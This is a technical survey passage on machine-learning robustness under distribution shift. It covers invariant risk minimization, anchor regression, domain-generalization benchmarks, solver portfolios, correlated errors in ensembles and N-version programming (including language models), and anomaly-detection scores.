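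*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when invariant risk minimization (IRM) succeeds. In the paper's model, each input mixes invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way in every environment, with dₑ environmental features, whose relationship to the label varies. If the mixing is linear and there is unlimited data, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than dₑ training environments. With dₑ or fewer, a predictor that also uses environmental features can satisfy IRM's invariance condition and have a lower loss.

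IRM can keep misleading environmental features if it is trained on too few environments. Suppose, for example, that X-rays have two environmental features, brightness and the position of a text label. At hospital A, these average 1 and 3 in patients with a disease, and −1 and −3 in the others. At hospital B, they average 3 and 1, and −3 and −1. Neither feature is equally informative at both hospitals, but their sum is, because it averages 4 in diseased patients at both (assuming that the features are equally noisy everywhere). IRM can therefore keep the sum. At hospital C, the features average −2 and 1 in diseased patients, so their sum averages −1, which the model would treat as evidence against the disease. If the training data had also included C, no combination of the two features would have been equally informative at all three hospitals, and IRM would have had to drop both.

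Real images probably have far more environmental features than any developer has hospitals to draw data from. The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on almost all of the training data and incurs almost no penalty, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model in environments sufficiently unlike those in training. If the relationship between the environmental features and the label reverses, this predictor can be wrong on more than 97% of cases. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and would score well, not that training will find it. But a low penalty cannot rule it out, and several later variants of IRM have the same problem.

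These methods also need an environment label for each example, which is awkward when conditions change gradually. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) instead uses the order in which the data were collected. It trains features to perform the task without triggering a detector of distribution shift. The detector is a conformal martingale, which repeatedly bets against the hypothesis that the data come from one unchanging source. The method adds the detector's average winnings, multiplied by λ, to the training loss. In one simulation, a robot learned from demonstrations in which the colours of a table and bowl changed slightly twice. Ordinary training failed on very different table colours, but the new method generalised to them.

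However, a stable feature is not necessarily a cause. If the share of exposed patients rose from 50% to 90% during data collection, exposure would trigger the detector, and the method might discard the only feature that reliably predicts infection. The method also cannot learn to ignore a colour that never changed in training.

### Anchor regression

A predictor that can withstand any change in its inputs is often too cautious, because real changes are limited. Anchor regression lets the analyst choose how much protection to buy. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use a variable A, the anchor, that nothing else in the model influences, such as the hospital or the experimental batch. Let r = y − bx be the prediction error, and r_A the part of it that the anchor predicts, such as the average error at each hospital. The method chooses the coefficient b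 that minimises

average of (r − r_A)² + γ × average of r_A².

With γ = 1, the two parts add up to the usual squared error, so this is ordinary regression. With γ = 0, the method ignores differences between hospitals. As γ grows, it pushes the average error at every hospital towards zero, and under some further assumptions b approaches the true causal effect. Computing b only requires centring the data, multiplying each hospital's averages of x and y by √γ while leaving the differences within hospitals alone, and running an ordinary regression.

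In one of their examples, A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, H is a hidden variable, and

x = A + H + noise
y = x + 2H + noise,

where H and both noise terms have a standard deviation of 1. The causal effect of x on y is 1. Ordinary regression gives 1.67, because a high x suggests a high H, which also raises y. In general, b = (γ + 4) ÷ (γ + 2). The table gives the expected squared error when something shifts x by a fixed amount.

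| Shift in x | γ = 0 (b = 2) | γ = 1 (b = 1.67) | γ = 5 (b = 1.29) | γ → ∞ (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient has the same error for every shift, but it is the best of the four only for shifts above about 3.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear models, the objective equals the worst expected squared error over all shifts up to √γ times as strong as those the anchor produced in training. Here γ = 5 therefore gives the lowest worst-case expected squared error over shifts of up to about 2.2.

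The protection only covers shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the data. In the example, A affects x but not H. If H shifted by 2, the expected squared error would be 21 with the causal coefficient and about 10 with the ordinary one, because the causal coefficient does not use the correlation between x and H. Predicting with the true effect of x on y can therefore be less accurate when an unmeasured variable shifts. If the anchor does affect H, anchor regression can protect against shifts in H even if nobody has identified H.

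### Comparisons with ordinary training

The obvious alternative to all these methods is ordinary training, which pools the environments and minimises the average error. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared it with eight methods designed for new environments, including IRM. Their testbed, DomainBed, contained seven sets of images, each from several environments, such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object. They withheld one environment at a time for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate, for each method and repeated the whole study three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

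The researchers chose the best settings in three ways: using held-out data from the training environments, leaving out each training environment in turn, or using data from the test environment. The third method uses information that a developer would not have. The table shows average accuracy in the test environments.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary, all seven sets | IRM, all seven sets | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
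|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Left-out training environment | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. Ordinary training also beat the best published averages on the four data sets where they made this comparison. The researchers attribute this to a larger network, varied training images, careful choice of settings and, on one data set, more data. They note that other methods might benefit from the same improvements.

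The exception in the table is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label to a different degree in each environment, with the relationship reversed in one. IRM gained almost 12 points on it, but only when the researchers chose IRM's settings using data from the test environment. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the environment in the other six sets changes how images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. Those sets are therefore a weak test of a method designed to ignore relationships that change.

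Salaudeen and colleagues made this objection more generally in 2025, arguing that such benchmarks contain too few harmful shifts for a method that removes unstable correlations to show a benefit. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows how much results depend on the choice of environments. Colour agreed with the label in two environments of Colored MNIST and went against it in a third, where the standard methods did badly. Adding another environment in which colour agreed with the label changed little, but adding one in which it disagreed brought accuracy in the worst environment much closer to the typical level. A benchmark can therefore make ordinary training look adequate by leaving out reversals, or make a hard shift look easy by including a similar one in training.

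Pretraining can make the results look too good, as with any held-out-group test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization does not address pretrained weights. This matters less for a developer who plans to use a pretrained network anyway than for a comparison of training methods.

### Causal features against all features

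Tables of named variables allow a more direct comparison than photographs, where nobody knows which learned features are causal. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. For each task, they picked the features that have a causal influence on the target, trained some models on these and others on all available features, and tested them in a different domain.

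Nastl and Hardt found that in all 16 tasks, models trained on all the features were more accurate than models trained only on the causal features, both in the original domain and in the new one. The causal models' accuracy also fell at least as much between domains. Methods designed to exploit causal structure did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. The main results held when the researchers allowed for mistakes in their classification of the variables.

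The first result is less surprising than it may seem, because a non-causal feature can lose a lot of its predictive value and still be worth using. In the clinic example, fever predicts infection with 90% accuracy and exposure with 80%. Suppose a drug reduces the share of infected patients who arrive with a fever from 90% to 75%, with no change among uninfected patients. Fever still predicts infection correctly 82.5% of the time. The share would have to drop below 70% before exposure became the better predictor.

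This does not explain why the causal models lost just as much accuracy as the others. A 2025 reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, offers an explanation. It reports that the relationship between several of the "causal" features and the target changed from one domain to another, while some non-causal features were stable. On this view, the study shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction did not hold in these data sets, and leaves open whether causal models transfer better when those assumptions hold.

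The reply is right about the theory, but it does not help developers much. They would choose causal features from knowledge of the subject, as Nastl and Hardt did, which cannot guarantee that the target's mechanism is the same in a new city. Tabular datasets on employment or health also omit many causes, which may be more or less common in that city. It would be better to select features by testing each one for stability across the available domains, as invariant causal prediction does, than by causal status alone.

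### How well discovery algorithms do

A developer could also let an algorithm pick the causes. When Nastl and Hardt tried this, the causal discovery algorithms either failed to run or chose variables that predicted no better than those the researchers had selected. Yet such algorithms had often done very well on simulated data, where the true causal graph is known.

In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found a reason for the gap. In typical simulations, each variable is a sum of its causes and some fresh noise, so variances tend to grow along the causal order. For example, if x is noise with a variance of 1, y is x plus fresh noise of the same variance, and w is y plus fresh noise of the same variance, then the variances of x, y and w are 1, 2 and 3. Sorting by variance gives the correct order without any causal reasoning. A simple method that exploits this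 pattern matched the strong results of some algorithms that search for a graph by continuous optimisation.

In real data, a variable's variance depends on its units. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies its variance by 3.24, which could move it to a later place in the order. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to the same variance, the same algorithms failed to find the true graph, or even the group of graphs with the same independences. Rescaling does not completely fix the benchmarks, because the simulations also leave a pattern in the covariances that an algorithm could exploit. The choice of units does not affect PC if its tests use correlations, which stay the same when variables are rescaled.

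*CausalBench* (2022) provides a harder test, using more than 400,000 samples from experiments that disturbed individual genes and measured the effects in single cells. Methods that used the information about interventions did no better than methods that ignored it, although it should have given them a large advantage. Causal methods also did no better than non-causal ones. The true gene network is unknown, so the benchmark scores methods partly on whether they recover strong effects of the interventions. Genes can regulate each other in loops, but many discovery methods assume they do not. The result may therefore reflect poor assumptions more than a lack of information in the data, but a developer who relies on these methods has the same problem in either case.

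### A few labels from the new setting

Most of these comparisons assume that the developer has no data from the new environment. Developers can often label a few cases there, and causal knowledge can then narrow down the models worth considering. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give the example of predicting skin cancer in a new group of patients in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* A model that uses only the causes of the disease should still work in the new group. A model that also uses a symptom would be more accurate if the symptom relates to the disease in the same way in both groups, but nobody knows in advance whether it does. The developer trains both models on the plentiful old data and uses the new labels to decide how much to rely on each.

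Whether this works depends on the margin, which is the difference between the candidates' errors in the new setting. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the labels are enough to exploit the best candidate if the margins exceed roughly

log(number of candidates) ÷ number of new labels.

This also requires enough old data to train the candidates well, and a limited change in the inputs. In favourable cases, the number of new labels needed to get within ε of the lowest possible error falls from the order of d/ε to the order of d, where d is the number of features. With 20 features and an ε of 0.01, that is a drop from roughly 2,000 labels to 20, ignoring constants. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new labels may require much larger margins, on the order of one over the square root of the number of labels, so the method uses a more careful procedure that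 combines candidates.

If the margin is smaller than this bound, no algorithm can reliably match the better of even two candidates, however much old data it has. Large changes in mechanisms produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the new setting is very different from the old one. The theory still relies on at least one candidate being a good model. If the new patients have a cause of skin cancer that nobody recorded, every candidate may be poor, and the labels can only show which is the least bad.

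## Combining several models

A developer who does not know which of several models will work best can keep them all as a portfolio, then either choose one for each case or combine their outputs. This helps against an unmodelled phenomenon if some of the models can handle it and the system can identify which ones, or if the models that fail do so in different ways.

### Choosing a solver for each problem

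Dietterich's main example is SATzilla, a program for solving satisfiability (SAT) problems. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, such as "A or B" and "not A or C". Solving it means finding values that satisfy every condition or proving that none exist. Engineers translate many practical tasks into this form, including scheduling and hardware verification. No solver is best on every problem, and one that is quick on most can be very slow on others.

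On a benchmark of 1,490 problems, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per problem, the best single solver solved 80% and SATzilla solved 92%. A selector that always picked the best solver for each problem would have solved them all. SATzilla works in three stages.

1. It runs two solvers very briefly. One searches systematically for up to 5 seconds, which is usually enough for 40–45% of the problems. The other uses a random search for up to 2 seconds and solves another 5–14%.
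2. If neither succeeds, SATzilla calculates 48 features of the problem, such as the number of variables and the progress of two one-second trial searches.
3. It uses these features to pick one of seven solvers, which runs for the rest of the time.

*SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) runs the solver with the shortest predicted running time, and if that one crashes, it tries the next best. Each solver has its own regression, fitted to problems on which it has already been timed, that predicts the logarithm of its running time from a problem's features. If the features take too long to calculate, SATzilla uses a backup solver that the designers chose in advance. The predictions are imperfect, so removing a solver from the portfolio sometimes improves the results. Nikolić (2011), in *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, replaces the regressions with a search for the most similar past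 problems, and claims that this is simpler and more efficient.

SATzilla can tolerate some bad choices of solver because a solver can check its own answer by substituting the values it found for the variables into each condition. Picking the wrong solver therefore wastes time but does not produce a false solution. With several processors, one can even run all the solvers at once and stop when any of them succeeds. Dietterich points out that most ensembles of learned models cannot check their own answers. If five classifiers give five different names to an insect, none of them can prove that its answer is right.

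*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so a portfolio that could recognise a correct answer would have scored 98.4%, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A majority vote of the 15 scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Weighting members by their record

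If a system cannot check answers when it gives them, it may still learn later which ones were right. It can then rely more on the members with the best record. The standard method is the Hedge algorithm, which *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. Each member starts with a weight of 1. In every round, the system follows one member, which it picks with a probability proportional to its weight. It then learns each member's loss, a number between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong), and updates the weights by the rule

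new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss),

where η controls how fast the weights change. Regret here means the system's total loss minus the total loss of whichever single member turns out to have been best. With K members, T rounds and η = √(8 ln K ÷ T),

expected regret ≤ √(T ln K ÷ 2).

With five models and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.11. A model that has made 20 more errors than another has about a tenth of the other's weight, and the system should make at most about 28 more errors than the best model. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (*Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, 2016) show that this bound is tight for the algorithm. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), no algorithm can improve on the √(T ln K) rate in the worst case. Following whichever model has made the fewest errors so far can do much better in easier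 cases, but it has no such guarantee.

The bound holds for any sequence of losses, even one that an adversary has chosen, so it does not depend on the future resembling the past. This is a rare advantage when the world may change in ways nobody has modelled. However, Hedge requires the loss that every member would have had in each round. This is easy to find for predictions, because each can be compared with the outcome. It is harder for actions, and *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a doctor, who sees only the result of the treatment the patient received.

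The guarantee is also relative to the best single model over the whole period. If every model calls a twig a stonefly, Hedge does too, and its regret is zero. The guarantee does not ensure a quick response to change either. Suppose one of two models is always right for 500 rounds and always wrong for the next 500, while the other does the opposite. With η set for 1,000 rounds, Hedge makes about 500 errors, because it needs almost the whole second half to undo the weights from the first. Each model alone also makes 500 errors, so the regret is close to zero, but a system that switched models right after the change would have made only one or two.

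### Combining models when none of them is true

Statisticians often want to combine models before use, on the basis of data they already have. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the true one:

weight of model k ∝ p(y|Mₖ) × p(Mₖ),

where y is the data and p(Mₖ) is the model's prior probability. This is the best possible method if one of the models is true and the priors are right. In the M-open case, as Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, explain, it ends up giving all the weight to the one false model that is closest to the truth. They recommend stacking instead, which chooses the weights that make the combination predict well. Each observation yᵢ takes a turn at being left out, and the weights w maximise

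Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ|y₋ᵢ, Mₖ),

where y₋ᵢ is all the data except yᵢ. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

In the paper's simplest example, the data come from a bell curve centred on 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models are bell curves of the same width, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the data accumulate, model averaging puts all the weight on the curve centred on 3, while stacking puts about 60% on that curve and 40% on the one centred on 4. In the simulations, stacking predicted new data better than model averaging except when the sample was extremely small.

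Stacking also handles near-copies, which are common in portfolios, better than model averaging does. If 15 observations have an average of 3.4, model averaging gives 82% of the weight to the curve centred on 3 and 18% to the curve centred on 4. If the analyst then adds nine more copies of the second curve and gives every model equal prior probability, the ten copies together get 69% of the weight, although there is no new evidence. Stacking would give the same combined prediction as before. A developer whose portfolio contains ten lightly modified versions of one network and a single version of another faces the same problem.

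Stacking becomes unstable when data are scarce, and Yao and colleagues found their leave-one-out estimates poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. The weights also reflect the conditions under which the analyst collected the data. More fundamentally, stacking can only mix the models it has. If the data were centred on 20, both methods would put all the weight on the curve centred on 8, and the prediction would be off by 12. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives stacking a Bayesian justification, but that justification does not extend to problems where nobody can specify the true model at all.

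### How shared errors limit averages and votes

The usual argument for combining models is that their errors partly cancel out. Suppose M models each make a numerical prediction, their errors average zero with variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average prediction's error is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ M.

Adding models shrinks only the second term. Ten models reduce the variance by 90% if ρ is 0, but no number of models can reduce it by more than half if ρ is 0.5.

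For language models, the correlation can be higher than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Leaving out questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made almost no difference. According to the formula, at a correlation of 0.77 the average of all three models has 85% of the variance of one model, and the average of a hundred equally similar models would still have 77%. The study puts typical correlations between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts would reduce the variance to 47% of one person's.

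A similar limit applies to votes. Suppose five models each give the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a majority decides. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong when three, four or five models are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.86%.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from a set of inputs on which all five fail. These are 5% of all inputs, and the vote is wrong on all of them. On the other 95%, each model is independently wrong about 5.3% of the time, so the vote is wrong about 0.1% of the time. The total is about 5.1%, or six times the figure for independent errors. Raising the number of models to 101 would remove the 0.1% but leave the 5%. This is a common-cause failure, in which several models fail at once for the same reason.

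### Independently written programs

Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, hoping to make different mistakes, and the system takes a vote on the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether this works in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the project with one another. The students produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

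Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed on about 127 cases. Two or more actually failed on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight programs failed.

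The reasons were often subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and thought the specification was sound. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of inaccurate statements about their work.

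*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with an expected 115. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs wrongly used the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same cases.

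Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for 218 of the 387. Without it, the average is about 173, so most of the gain came from outvoting a single outlier. The median was zero failures for both single programs and votes. Voting therefore protects well against an unusually bad member, but much less well against a mistake that many members share.

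*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect on 224 smaller programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

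Testing cannot show whether a particular set of programs is independent enough for a dangerous task. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such software needs. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that two programs fail together at most once in a billion runs would take three billion runs without a joint failure.

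### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors on a much larger scale. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and counted how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
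|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The comparison with random choice exaggerates the similarity, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people answering independently would also tend to choose the same ones. But the reason for the agreement makes no difference to a voting system. On the Colombian law questions, models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

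Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Replacing a portfolio's weak models with strong ones will therefore reduce the number of errors, but the remaining errors are more likely to be shared.

Using another language model to judge the answers, in place of SATzilla's check, is also less reliable when the models share errors. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Running a program on test cases is a better check, but it can still miss errors. All 48 programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment passed 200 tests, but 21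 of them later failed at least once.

Common-cause failure can also affect separate organisations that each use one model. Kim and colleagues simulated firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Careful human recruiters would also have rejected many of these applicants, some of whom would have been unsuitable. But an applicant whom the models all underrate has little chance of an interview at any firm.

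### Making the members differ

The easiest way to build a portfolio of neural networks is to train the same design several times from different random starting points and average the outputs. This is called a deep ensemble, and it usually improves accuracy. Researchers had also hoped that the differences between members would make an ensemble better than a single network at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

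Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that one larger network can provide the same benefits as an ensemble. Diversity among the members did not meaningfully improve the ensemble's uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. An ensemble's accuracy on such data was also about what one would predict from its accuracy on ordinary data. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a practical way to get these improvements, for example when a developer already has several small networks. But a developer should not treat the predictions of five networks with the same design as independent.

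Combining methods works better when they have different strengths. In SATzilla, the random search solves problems in 2 seconds that the systematic search could not solve in 5. For programs written by language models, Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing models improved voting much more than mixing programming languages or prompts did, but the models were still far from independent. The models probably learned from much of the same text, and they all worked from the same specification.

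Members can also receive different information. Dietterich recommends "knowledge-level portfolios", in which a system understands the same thing in several ways. In an example he borrows from Marvin Minsky, one can recognise a toy arch by its structure, as two upright blocks with a third on top, or by its function, since a child who pushes a toy car through it has to change hands. An oddly shaped arch may fail one test and pass the other. Dietterich adds that learning from several independent views of an object takes less data, but he complains that almost all AI systems of the time understood things in only one way.

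For the insect classifier, the second view could be a DNA test. A twig that looks like a caddisfly does not have caddisfly DNA, so the two methods would rarely make the same mistake. But separate sensors do not guarantee independence. If experts used the photographs to label the DNA samples, any species they misidentified would be mislabelled in both data sets. A developer should look for anything the combined models share, including labels, specifications and power supplies.

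A more direct approach is to train the members to disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduces DivDis, a two-stage method for cases where more than one rule fits the training data. In the earlier example of a classifier trained only on black dogs and on cats of other colours, both "black means dog" and "dog-shaped means dog" fit the training data perfectly, and ordinary training may settle on colour because it is simpler.

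1. It trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but whose predictions are as independent as possible on unlabelled data from the new setting. With white dogs and black cats among the unlabelled images, one classifier might learn colour and another might learn shape.
2. A person labels a few of the new images, and the system keeps the classifier that gets them right. If the two classifiers disagree about a white dog, one label can be enough to choose between them.

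The researchers report substantially higher performance when many different rules fit the training data, and found that the classifiers learned features that complemented each other. The method needs some unlabelled data from the new setting and a few labels, so it is useful to a developer who has images from a new city or hospital. It cannot prepare a system for something that is missing from those images too. It also doesn't add new categories, so two classifiers that sort animals into cats and dogs will still have no label for a fox.

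### Disagreement as a warning

A system can react to disagreement between its members even when it cannot tell which one is right. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples where there was a safe response whichever program had failed. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate processors calculated the settings for the slats and flaps on the wings. If the results differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself after a short delay, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs gave different results.

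How well disagreement works as a warning depends heavily on whether the models' errors are independent. The table uses the five models from the voting example, each wrong 10% of the time. It assumes only two possible answers, so wrong models always agree with each other, and it counts any disagreement as a warning.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that cause a warning | 41% | 23% |
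| Majority wrong, when there is a warning | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| All five wrong, when there is no warning | 0.002% | 6.5% |

If the models' errors are independent, unanimous answers are almost always right, but the models disagree and trigger a warning on two inputs out of five. If the errors are shared, the majority is wrong more than ten times as often when the models all agree as when they disagree. Discarding every disputed answer would then raise the error rate from 5.1%, the rate for a plain majority vote on all inputs, to 6.5%.

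Real portfolios lie between these extremes. On the Colombian law questions, the majority was wrong on 15.7% of questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%. So in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, at least one model gave the correct answer, and a warning triggered by any dissent would have caught the error. But 15 models of uneven quality must also disagree on many questions that the majority gets right, which would cause false alarms. Requiring several dissenters would reduce these but miss more of the errors.

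A pair of programs offers less protection. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 of the million cases. Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, also failed on all 323. A system that compared the two programs would have detected version 8's failures only when their wrong outputs differed. Anyone who chose the programs because they came from different universities would have had no reason to expect these shared failures.

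Unmodelled phenomena are especially likely to produce agreement of this kind when all the models have the same gap. Five insect classifiers trained on the same 54 groups will all call a twig an insect. Nothing in the training data determined their answers for twigs, so they may disagree about which insect it is, and the system can then raise a warning. But if the twig is thin and brown and resembles one particular stonefly, all five may name that stonefly with high confidence. The problem is worse when a potato is blocking a car's tail pipe, because models that rely only on fuel and battery charge will all wrongly predict that the car will start, whatever method each uses.

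## Scoring single inputs for novelty

When all the models in a portfolio have the same gap, they can agree on a wrong answer. A system can instead compute an anomaly score, which measures how much an input differs from the training data. Most scores use the network's features, the few hundred or few thousand numbers in its second-to-last layer that the last layer turns into a prediction.

### Distance and isolation

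An input is suspicious if it lies far from every training example. The simplest score is the distance to the nearest training example, or the average distance to the k nearest, which depends less on a single odd example. Both scores can mislead if some groups of training examples are more spread out than others.

Suppose the training data contain three mayflies 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 mm long and three stoneflies 20, 22 and 24 mm long. A 26 mm object is 2 mm from its nearest neighbour, which is a normal gap between stoneflies. An 11.2 mm object is 1 mm from its nearest neighbour, but that is ten times the usual gap between mayflies. The local outlier factor accounts for this difference in spacing by dividing an input's distance to its neighbours by the neighbours' distances to their own neighbours. Using one neighbour for each calculation, the 26 mm object scores 1 and the 11.2 mm object scores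 10.

The Mahalanobis method measures distance to the known classes instead of to single examples. It calculates the average features μₖ of each class k and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The score of an input with features z is the smallest value, over all the classes, of

(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the features usually vary a lot. With a single feature whose standard deviation is 2, an input 6 units from the nearest class average scores (6 ÷ 2)², or 9.

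An isolation forest scores novelty without computing distances. It builds many random trees, each of which repeatedly splits the training examples at a random value of a random feature until every example is alone. Unusual inputs end up alone after few splits. If h is the number of splits for an input, averaged over the trees, and c is the number expected for a typical example, the score is 2^(−h/c). When c is 10, an input that takes 10 splits scores 0.5, and a more unusual one that takes 4 scores 0.76.

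### Reconstruction and density

Another approach is to give a network a task at which it should fail on unfamiliar inputs. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, then rebuilds the image from them. The novelty score is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. Dietterich gives an early example, a self-driving van from the 1990s called NavLab. Its network predicted the steering angle and also reproduced the camera image, and a poor reproduction suggested that the predicted angle was unreliable.

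The compression must be tight enough that the network can rebuild only familiar kinds of images. If it is too loose, the network learns to compress images in general and rebuilds unfamiliar ones just as well. Dietterich says very few people can get this method to work with deep networks.

A generative model can score novelty more directly. It estimates the probability density p(x) of the training data, and the score is −log p(x), which is high for inputs to which the model assigns low density.

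### Confidence and the maximum logit

A classifier already produces numbers that can serve as anomaly scores. Its last layer computes a logit ℓₖ for each class k, which is a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(ℓₖ) ÷ Σ exp(ℓⱼ), summed over all classes j.

Softmax confidence is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class, and a low value suggests that the input is novel. Entropy is calculated from all the class probabilities and is highest when they are equal, so a high value suggests novelty. The maximum logit is the classifier's largest output before softmax converts the outputs to probabilities, and a low value suggests novelty.

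The maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit can rank inputs differently because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, logits of 10, 4 and 4 give the first class a probability of 99.5%, and so do logits of 5, −1 and −1. The maximum logit drops from 10 to 5, so only that score is lower when the second input matches its best class less strongly.

The table shows what each method requires. It includes outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about a collection of foreign examples.

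| Method | Class labels | Example outliers | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to neighbours, local outlier factor | No | No | None |
| Isolation forest | No | No | Random trees |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | No | Averages and a covariance matrix |
| Reconstruction error | No | No | An autoencoder |
| Density | No | No | A generative model |
| Softmax confidence, entropy, maximum logit | Yes | No | None beyond the classifier |
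| Outlier exposure | Yes | Yes | The classifier itself |

A method that needs no labels still depends on them indirectly if it uses a classifier's features, because the labels determined which features the classifier learned.

### Results on image benchmarks

Isolation forests looked like the best choice for tabular data. *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich) describes a benchmarking study in which they came first of eight detectors. They did much worse on features learned from images. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) trained networks on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, and used the other 20 as novel classes. The table gives the average AUROC over five random choices of classes.

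| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.717 |
| Entropy | 0.681 |
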